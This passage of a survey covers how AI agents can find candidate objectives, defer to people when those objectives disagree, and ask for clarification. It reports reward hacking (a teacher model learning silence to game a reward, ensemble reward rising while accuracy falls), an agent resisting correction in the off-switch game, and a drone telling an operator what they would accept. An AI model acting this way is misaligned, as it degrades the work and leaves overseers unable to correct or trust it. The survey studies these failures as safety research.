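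Computing Z(w) exactly is usually impossible because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it either by using a random sample of proxies or by summing over paths instead of proxies. The second method amounts to running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the agent had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training.

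To act on the posterior, the agent in the experiments drew a set of weights from it and chose the path with the best reward under the worst of them. Picking the worst weights separately at each step was more robust than picking them once for the whole path, probably because a single sample then only has to capture the danger of one type of terrain. A worst-case choice also changes if the designer adds a constant to the features, so the rewards need a reference point. Of the reference points tested, the average features of the training behaviour worked best.

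### Lavaland

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the proxy did not need to penalise lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot received a clear indicator for each terrain. The first version added lava to the test maps. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally could then head for the lava. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both versions, because weights that penalised lava, or that relied on the other sensor, would have produced the same behaviour in training.

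Two harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 noisy measurements per square. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the method avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target.

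Lava is unfamiliar as well as dangerous, so a good novelty detector might have done just as well in most of these tests. The two-sensor version is closer to the case of the old file that is still used daily, since each reading is familiar and only the combination is new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions will be key. For that purpose, the method's main output is the weighted list of candidate objectives, and worst-case planning is only one way to use it.

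### Training hypotheses to disagree

Inverse reward design needs a designer to supply the features and the family of reward functions. Diversification instead trains a neural network to find the candidates. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method for classifying images and text. Its running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds would both label all of these pictures correctly. A single picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to tell them apart.

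DivDis uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. All the heads learn to fit the labelled training data. They also see unlabelled data from the new setting, where the training pushes their predictions apart. The total loss is

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The third stops a head from giving every new input the same label. The λs weight the last two terms.

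Rewarding the heads for contradicting each other could produce a head that always gives the opposite answer to the first. Such a head still relies on the same feature, so it isn't a new hypothesis. The mutual information term penalises it because its predictions can be determined exactly from the first head's.

In the second stage, a person labels a few of the unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, though in one experiment a single label was enough.

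In one test of DivDis, every training photograph showed either a water bird on a water background or a land bird on a land background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks was right 34.8% of the time, and using the labels to pick the better one raised that only to 36.0%. A few answers from a person help very little if both networks have learned to classify birds by the background.

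DivDis does not always perform best. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1%, but this required labels for the group of each validation picture. When the methods were tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

For an agent, the bigger limitation is that somebody has to collect unlabelled data from the new setting before the agent makes decisions there. DivDis can separate "old" from "unused" only if the unlabelled files include some that are old but still used, or new but unused. Nobody has to know in advance that this distinction matters, which is an improvement over choosing the right training levels by hand.

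### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied diversification to CoinRun with ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right and saving images from the first 50 time steps of each, without receiving any reward. ACE used these images and the labelled training data to produce two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

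The researchers used the hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For the other agent, a person could look at an image that scored highly under each hypothesis and pick the one that showed success. That one bit of information selected the coin, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps with ACE's own estimate of the coin reward. Each agent then played 50,000 test levels:

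| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The single answer improved the result by 6.28 percentage points over averaging. This is clarification, since the person settled the objective once and the agent made every later decision. The recordings also suggest that the agent was pursuing the coin. In one level it turned back for a coin, while the standard agent had left that coin behind and kept jumping against the end wall.

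Armstrong and colleagues' result is more modest than their claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge and shown that the wider problem is solvable. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the score doesn't separate levels in which it died from levels in which it ignored the coin. That agent also had extra training in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't. The experiment covers one game with two obvious hypotheses. ACE is proprietary, and the paper contains little detail beyond ACE's use of unlabelled data and diversification, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the right two hypotheses.

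### Why ordinary ensembles share their mistakes

A more common way to get several candidates is to train the same kind of model several times. For language models, this usually means training an ensemble of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for pretraining with five for fine-tuning.

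The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about answers that a language model had produced by optimising for reward. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. So an ensemble exposes some of what the data leave open. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles were harder to exploit than single reward models, especially when the members had been pretrained separately.

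Other errors were common to every member of the ensemble. Language models trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Every member gave high scores to these outputs. Different random seeds make the members vary, but their training has no equivalent of the extra loss term in DivDis, which pushes models towards different interpretations of the data.

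More recent work has found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems with the judgements of several evaluator models as its reward. Its accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept climbing, as had also happened with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce this kind of exploitation, but notes that members fine-tuned from the same base model may develop correlated errors, which averaging can't remove.

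Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas that explain why disagreement misses these errors. Take J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Assuming that any constant offset is the same for all judges,

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ) (J − 1)/J

For five judges with σ² = 1 and independent errors, the variance of the average error is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the variance of the average error rises to 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 0.16. The five judges are then worth about 1.2 independent ones. A trigger based on their disagreement would fire less often as their average verdict became less reliable.

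Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish an error that all the judges share from a real difference in quality. If every judge overrated long answers by the same amount, the scores would be identical to those from accurate judges in a case where long answers really were that much better. Telling these cases apart therefore requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is another fallible judge, its own noise looks like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

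### When the intended objective is not among the candidates

All of these methods can miss the person's actual objective. Suppose the storage agent has found both "delete old files" and "delete unused files", but its owner also has to keep any file that a court may ask for. The agent comes across an old, unused file that is evidence in a lawsuit. Deleting it satisfies both candidate objectives, so the agent sees no disagreement between them.

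In inverse reward design, a candidate reward with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero, whatever the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants.

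DivDis finds only as many hypotheses as it has heads, and only ones that differ on the unlabelled data. It then keeps the most accurate head even if all of them are poor. ACE's two hypotheses for CoinRun were reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin, but a third objective, to keep going right, also fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept going right even past the end wall. More heads would help find some of the missed objectives, but would also produce more hypotheses that nobody would intend and more pointless disagreements for a person to settle.

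A person's answers can reveal that the agent's list of candidate objectives is incomplete. For example, the owner might choose to keep a file that every candidate favors deleting. But an agent that asks only when the candidates favor different actions will never ask about that file. It could sometimes catch such cases by also asking about files that look unusual, or by asking about a small share of decisions chosen at random, independently of the list.

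Even that would leave some omissions in place, because the person can't see the difference either. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator a camera feed and laser measurements that the operator can't interpret. The drone may have better information than the operator about the size and distance of an obstacle. If it reports what the operator would accept instead of its own estimate, the operator has no direct way to correct it, however often the drone asks.

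## Deferring where the candidate objectives disagree

Once an agent has a list of candidate objectives, a natural rule is to act when they all recommend the same action and defer to a human otherwise. This rule comes from the theory of classifiers that may decline to answer, which shows when the rule prevents all mistakes and when it leaves the classifier unable to answer anything.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

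*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the rule for data with no labelling errors. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, which are possible ways of labelling inputs, and sees *m* labelled examples. The hypotheses that label all the examples correctly form the *version space*. The learner labels a new input if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label, and otherwise abstains.

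If the true rule is in the class, this learner never makes a mistake. Correct examples can't eliminate the true rule, so it stays in the version space, and any unanimous answer must match it. This holds wherever the new input comes from, even in the setting that Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, where an adversary can insert any input it likes into the stream.

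No other error-free learner can answer more often. If another learner answers an input on which two surviving hypotheses differ, its answer contradicts at least one of them. That hypothesis could still be true, so the learner can't guarantee zero errors.

For a finite class F, El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 10 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 99%. With 1,000 hypotheses the guarantee drops to about 30%.

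The guarantee that the agent will rarely ask, unlike the guarantee against errors, requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples. In the storage agent's training, the old files were exactly the unused ones. Among similar files, it would rarely need to ask. On a computer where people open old files every day, it would ask much more often, but it still wouldn't delete a file that should be kept under the true objective.

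### When coverage collapses

With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner may never answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many points the learner has seen on one arc, a new point on it lies outside the polygon that those points form. Some straight line then fits all the examples but puts the new point on the wrong side, so the learner abstains on essentially every input, for any finite number of examples. Coverage can be much higher on less contrived data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that it approaches 100% as examples accumulate when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

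Goel and colleagues explain the general case with the *star number*. Take one hypothesis and a set of inputs, and suppose that for each input there is another hypothesis that differs from the first on that input and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. If it is infinite, no error-free learner can guarantee that its abstention rate will fall towards zero for every distribution of inputs.

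The storage agent runs into this if its candidates include "delete unused files, except this one" for every possible file. For each file, one candidate then disagrees with the others, so the agent has to ask about every file. Rules with one cut-off, such as "delete files older than some number of days", have a star number of only 2, and a learner looking for the cut-off abstains on average on at most about 18 of 10,000 ordinary inputs. But the star number is infinite for rules with two cut-offs, such as "delete files between 30 and 90 days old".

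One remedy is to let the learner guess sometimes and learn from its mistakes. Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that abstains on only a handful of ordinary inputs and makes a number of mistakes that grows slowly with time. It needs to know the distribution of ordinary inputs and to receive the correct label after each answer it gives. A deferring agent usually learns what its owner wants only when it asks, because the owner may never notice a mistake such as deleting the wrong file.

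### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework usually called KWIK. It appeared two years before El-Yaniv and Wiener's paper and has the right kind of feedback, because the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it says "I don't know". The environment may choose the inputs adversarially. A run fails if the learner gives even one inaccurate answer, and the probability of failure must stay below δ. The learner must also keep the number of times it says "I don't know" below a fixed bound.

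For a finite hypothesis class H without noise, the KWIK learner uses the same unanimity rule. It outputs "I don't know" only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so each correct answer it then receives eliminates at least one of them. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. An agent with ten candidate objectives would ask at most nine questions, whatever order the files came in.

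This limit is less useful for large classes. Suppose the true rule requires some unknown combination of n yes-or-no properties, such as "old, unused and not shared". A learner that can guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes in finding the rule. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 properties.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns costs, which is close to learning a reward. It travels repeatedly between two points by one of three paths. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0. On the middle path the agent learns that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations, and they make the middle path appear to have the lowest cost, at 13. An agent that settled on those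 weights would take the middle path forever, although the top path costs 12.

The KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. A stretch with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because its features are the difference between those of the two stretches the agent has seen, which cost 3 and 1. The data don't determine the cost of a stretch with features [0, 0, 1]. Li, Littman and Walsh have the agent explore that stretch. If exploring were dangerous, the agent could ask a person about the stretch instead.

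A learner needs more observations to be certain when the answers are noisy. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, their algorithm outputs "I don't know" 738 times. Noise also means that one contrary label no longer rules out a hypothesis. The learner in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) therefore collects a batch of labels, then drops the hypotheses that fit it clearly worse than the best one. Dropping hypotheses sooner reduces abstentions but raises the risk of discarding the true one.

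### From labels to actions

For an agent, the hypotheses become candidate objectives and the labels become best actions. Let A_R(s) be the set of actions that are best in state s under reward function R, counting later consequences. The agent can act alone if the sets A_R(s) for all candidates R share at least one action. It has to compare all the sets at once, because every two sets can share an action even when no action is in all of them, as with {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}.

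Candidate objectives can assign different rewards to deleting an old, unused file and still all rank deletion as the best action. An agent that deferred whenever the rewards differed would ask its owner about this file. It might keep asking forever, because the owner's choices can't reveal differences in reward that never affect a choice, such as those from the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues describe. An agent that deferred only when the candidates' best actions differed would avoid these questions.

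Deferring only where the candidates disagree also works over several steps. If an action is best under every candidate, the agent loses nothing under any of them by taking it, as long as later decisions are good. If the best actions under two objectives first differ at step ten, the agent can take the first nine steps on its own. If an early step would rule out something needed later to do well under one candidate, the candidates already disagree at that step.

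But the agent now has to find the best action under each candidate, which can mean solving a separate planning problem for every one. Strict unanimity also treats all disagreements alike, so the agent must ask even when the disagreement comes from a candidate with a probability of one in a million, or when the actions differ very little in value.

### The lowest probability that any model assigns

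People also don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so one odd decision by the owner could eliminate the right candidate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a rule that handles this. Its agent imitates a *demonstrator*, the person who would otherwise decide. The agent has a set of models, each of which predicts the probability of every action the demonstrator might take next, based on everything that has happened so far. It doesn't have to separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be impossible from behaviour alone. But it also learns to copy the person's mistakes.

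At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability, or weight, of each model by Bayes' rule, using only the choices that the demonstrator made.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

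Suppose the storage agent has three models of what its owner would do with the old file in daily use:

| Model | Weight | Probability of "delete" | Probability of "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the third model counts if its weight is at least 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.05. Its weight is 0.1, so all three models count. The lowest probability that any of them assigns is 0.1 for "delete" and 0.1 for "leave", so the agent deletes the file with probability 0.1, leaves it with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.8.

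With α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the second model, which stays, and 0.2 for the third, which drops out. The lowest probabilities are now 0.8 for "delete" and 0.1 for "leave", so the agent asks with probability only 0.1.

If the third model is correct, the owner would delete such a file 10% of the time. With α = 0.05, the total probability of deletion is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, including the cases where the agent asks and the owner says to delete. With α = 0.2, it is 0.81. An agent using a weighted average of the three models would delete the file with probability 0.79 and never ask, so at α = 0.2 the rule offers no protection against this mistake.

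The rule responds to disagreement between models and ignores randomness that they agree on. If all three gave "delete" a probability of 0.5, the entropy would be at its maximum of 1 bit, but the agent would choose at random without asking. It would delete such files as often as the owner does, but not necessarily the same ones. If the owner's choices look random only because the agent can't see what they depend on, it may delete files the owner would have kept.

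### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the demonstrator exactly matches one of the models and that this model has a positive prior weight w. The set of models can be countably infinite. The theorems hold in any environment and don't require it to restart. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the agent could start again after each episode, so it doesn't cover mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

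The first result is that the true model always stays in the set the agent considers with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. In the example, if the weights are priors and the third model is true, α = 0.05 guarantees only a 50% chance of this, and guaranteeing 99% requires α = 0.001. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody has yet identified the true model, and they have no general method for estimating its prior.

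They also prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, though the agent may never stop asking entirely. As long as the true model stays in the set, the agent's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

The remaining theorems require that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. One shows that the average difference per step between what happens under the agent and what would have happened under the demonstrator shrinks to zero. Another gives an upper bound on the probability of any event under the agent. This bound goes to zero, though very slowly, as the probability of the event if the demonstrator made every decision goes to zero.

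If the true model is in the set, taking the minimum probability across models ensures that the agent never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The demonstrator may also pick that action when the agent asks, so the action's total probability is at most twice the demonstrator's own. These factors could multiply over many steps, so it matters that the agent asks less often over time.

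The bounds are far too loose to predict how many questions an agent will ask. In a toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients. A client quits if the recommendations stop looking like the demonstrator's. The agent had about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked 487 times on average, with a spread of 53, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight involved a client, so the queries covered roughly 4% of the recommendations. If all the models started equally likely, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

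### Reinforcement learning with a cautious imitator

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same rule to limit what an agent learns from an imperfect reward. Developers often train a language model by reward while penalising it for departing from a base model that predicts human text. The base model can't rule out everything that people would never do, especially in new situations, so it gives many such actions a small probability. Reward training can then make one of these actions common while incurring only a small penalty.

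In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Even with a fairly tight limit on how far it could move from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too. A judge model chose the base model's conversations over this teacher's 89% of the time.

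Replacing the base model with the minimum over plausible models would avoid this in theory. If the true demonstrator would never take an action, at least one model in the set gives it zero probability, so the minimum is also zero. But the minimum is intractable to compute exactly, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues have no good approximation to test. They are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the main possibilities. That argument would be hard to make, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared many of their errors.

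### Weighing how much the agent could lose

The minimum rule compares probabilities of actions, so it can't distinguish a disagreement about a temporary file from one about somebody's thesis. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure disagreement by its cost. Their robot infers a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations and takes the most probable one as its best guess. It plans a policy π for that guess, then calculates how much π would lose if some other reward function R were right:

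loss(s, R) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

The loss from following policy π in state s is V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s), where V*_R(s) is the best expected return available from s under reward function R and V^π_R(s) is the expected return from following π. The robot draws many reward functions from its distribution and calculates the loss under each. The 95th percentile of these losses is the *value-at-risk*. The robot asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest value-at-risk, updates its distribution and repeats until the value-at-risk is below a chosen limit in every state.

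An agent could use the same quantity, the 95th percentile of the loss, to decide when to defer on individual decisions. In the earlier example, "delete old files" had a probability of 0.7, and deleting the old file in daily use gave a reward of −20 under "delete unused files". The loss from deleting it is therefore 0 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3, which puts the 95th percentile at 20. With a limit of 0.5, the agent would ask about this file, but it would act alone on a file where the two objectives differed by only 0.1.

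The 95th percentile also misses large losses that have less than a 5% chance of occurring. If the probability of "delete unused files" drops to 4%, the 95th percentile of the loss is zero, and it would still be zero if deleting the file caused a loss of 20,000.

In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot that asked where its best action was most uncertain asked its second question about a state next to a blue square. Every route from there crossed blue squares, so the answer couldn't improve the robot's choices. A robot using the value-at-risk method asked about a yellow square that it could avoid. This method also reduced losses faster in larger random grids. In a test with few informative states, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the value-at-risk method to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

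In another experiment, a simulated person marked the good and bad parts of the robot's behaviour. The robot learned more per question when it chose questions to maximise information about the reward than when it used value-at-risk, but choosing each question took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk.

The researchers also had a robot learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. Its placements were more accurate when it asked about the riskiest of 50 random arrangements than when it asked random questions. The value-at-risk stayed above the worst measured error. These tests used simulated preferences from the family of reward functions that the robot was considering, so they don't show whether the value-at-risk would stay above the error for a preference outside that family.

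### Caution with a help action

Another approach gives the agent an action for asking for help and lets it learn when to use it. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) train many neural networks to predict the reward, each from a different random initialisation. In each training round, the agent draws N of these networks, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy against those k. With k = N, it optimises for average performance across the networks drawn, and with k = 1 and a large N, it optimises for nearly the worst case.

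This *k-of-N* rule responds to the size of rare losses. If the dissenting objective has a probability of 4%, it will appear at least once among 20 draws in 56% of rounds, and the policy then has to improve its performance under that objective.

In the main test, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose one of eleven actions. Ten named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh represented asking for help and always earned 0.25. Nobody told the agent which action was safe. The agent then saw pictures of clothing and letters.

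| Setting for the 1-of-20 agent | Pictures on which it asked for help |
|---|---|
| Digits, worst case for each picture | 2% |
| Clothing, worst case for each picture | 89% |
| Letters, worst case for each picture | 68% |
| Clothing, one worst case for all pictures | 29% |
| Letters, one worst case for all pictures | 6% |

An ordinary agent, which optimised for a single network, asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing. The cautious agent still labelled at least 96% of the digits correctly. The gap between 89% and 29% comes from how the rule picks the worst networks. If it picks them for all pictures together, no network is likely to be bad for every picture, so the agent has less reason to ask for help.

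The method works because the networks learn that asking for help always earns the same reward. Their predictions for asking agree even on an unfamiliar picture, while their predictions for the other actions vary. Networks trained on only 1% of the data hadn't learned this, and lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. In another version, help was worth asking for only when a signal showed that it was available, and the cautious agents never asked when it was unavailable.

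Clothing and letters are unfamiliar inputs, so this test doesn't separate the effect of an unclear objective from the effect of novelty. A driving task in the same paper comes closer to doing so. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the agent lost points for hitting one. The data therefore fitted both "avoid obstacles" and "avoid obstacles in ditches". When obstacles appeared on the road, ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer. The agents couldn't ask for help in this task, so they could only drive more carefully.

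Extreme caution can also lead an agent to do nothing rather than ask. In the storage example, leaving the file earns 0 under both objectives. If the agent asks and the owner decides well, the result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under "delete old files" and −0.5 under "delete unused files". An agent that considers only the worst case leaves the file alone, because 0 is better than −0.5. However, asking has a higher expected reward, 0.2 compared with 0.

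### Computation and the prior

| Rule | The agent asks when | Main computational cost | Role of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No action is best under all candidates | Finding or ruling out a dissenting candidate | Determines which candidates are on the list |
| Minimum over models | The lowest probabilities leave a remainder | Updating every model on the full history | Determines which models count, through α |
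| Value-at-risk | The percentile loss exceeds a limit | Solving for the best policy under each sampled reward | Determines which losses fall beyond the percentile |
| k-of-N | Asking does best under the k worst samples | Training many networks and evaluating the policy on each | Implicit in how the networks are trained |

An agent can sometimes check whether all the candidate objectives agree without listing them. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training examples with one label and check whether any linear classifier still fits, then do the same with the other label. If a classifier fits in both cases, the learner abstains. An agent could similarly look for one plausible objective that favours deleting a file and another that favours keeping it, and defer if it finds both. For richer classes of objectives, deciding whether such an objective exists can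 be hard.

The graded rules have only been practical in small problems. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's toy example is manageable because each model consists of 12 features that the agent can learn independently. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks, and their method also needs a small number of states, known transition probabilities and an exact evaluation of the policy in every round.

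Unanimity is the least sensitive to the prior, because the agent asks if any candidate objective disagrees, whatever its weight. Under the other rules, the agent does not have to ask about every far-fetched exception, but it can discount the true objective if the designers gave it too low a probability.

### When the true objective is missing

None of the rules guarantees good behaviour if the true objective isn't among the candidates. In the example of the old, unused file that was evidence in a lawsuit, the candidates' agreement gives the agent a reason to act, the calculated value-at-risk is zero, and there is no bad case for k-of-N to include.

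If the owner makes a choice inconsistent with every remaining candidate objective, the version space becomes empty, and Li, Littman and Walsh's learner can conclude that the true objective was never among the candidates. This inference is reliable only when there is no noise. A probabilistic model can attribute almost any single choice to chance, so probability may shift to whichever wrong candidate fits best. As that candidate comes to dominate, disagreement falls and the agent asks less.

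The KWIK framework limits the number of "I don't know" responses whether or not the truth is in the class, so a learner can use up its questions and then answer wrongly with no further warning. Li, Littman and Walsh left the case where the truth is outside the class as an open problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener later proved in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under certain conditions, a classifier can match the best hypothesis in its class while abstaining on a shrinking share of inputs. But that hypothesis may still be wrong about the lawsuit, and finding it can be computationally hard.

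In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, an agent that is unsure of its objective has an incentive to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this incentive weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person's decisions are unreliable. It also cites a result by Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can still resist correction. Such an agent may treat the order to stop as the person's mistake.

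## Noticing that an instruction to a language agent is ambiguous

A language agent usually starts with an instruction rather than a list of candidate objectives, so it has to notice that the instruction is ambiguous before it can apply the rules for comparing candidates. Most research on this problem tests clarification, not deferral.

### How instructions fall short

Suppose an office manager asks a storage agent to clear space on a shared drive. "Delete old files" leaves out how old the files must be. "Delete the files we don't need" can be read in several ways. "Delete the 2023 folder" conflicts with the office's written policy if the folder holds invoices that staff have to keep.

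The same three categories appear in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software and database tasks. Missing information accounts for 42% of its 1,131 gaps, such as the definition of "quick" in a request for the number of "quick pit stops". Ambiguous requests make up 36%, such as a query about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a search for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

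When an instruction omits a value or can be read in two ways, the agent has several candidate objectives and can check whether they disagree. This check doesn't work when an instruction contradicts itself, because no objective satisfies all of it and the agent has nothing to compare, so someone has to say which demand takes priority.

Some ambiguities appear only after work has begun. The instruction "Delete files older than a year" seems clear until the agent finds an old file that somebody opens every morning. An agent that checks the instruction for ambiguity only at the start will miss such cases.

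*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence on what real users leave out of their requests to deep research agents, which search the literature over many steps and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used one for two weeks and rephrased their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample includes only questions that failed the first time, so it doesn't show how often people omit information.

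### Scoring the request separately from the action

Matsnev has the agent report how complete the request is at every step. The agent writes out its reasoning, then gives a request uncertainty between 0 and 1 with an explanation, then names an action, and finally reports its confidence in that action. The prompt defines three points on the first scale:

- 0 means that the goal has exactly one correct interpretation.
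- 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state.
- 1 means that critical details are missing.

The agent must request clarification if its request uncertainty reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. The storage agent might report an action confidence of 0.95 for deleting the old file that is still in daily use, but a request uncertainty of 0.6. It would then ask about the file, which it would have deleted based on action confidence alone. The agent reports request uncertainty before it chooses an action so that the score can influence the choice. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities.

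Matsnev tested it on versions of WebShop (online shopping) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) in which half of the tasks had been made incomplete. The incomplete shopping requests kept the product type and price limit but left out details such as colour or material. The incomplete household tasks left out either the object or its destination ("put a mug somewhere"). An agent that asked for clarification on an incomplete task received the original instruction and continued.

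Five models took part: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Matsnev compared the method with two others that use a single confidence score. One discards the score after each step, and the other keeps it in the agent's history. The results use F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests that came on incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked):

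F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Mean F1, ALFWorld | Mean F1, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Single score, kept in history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking on every task (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

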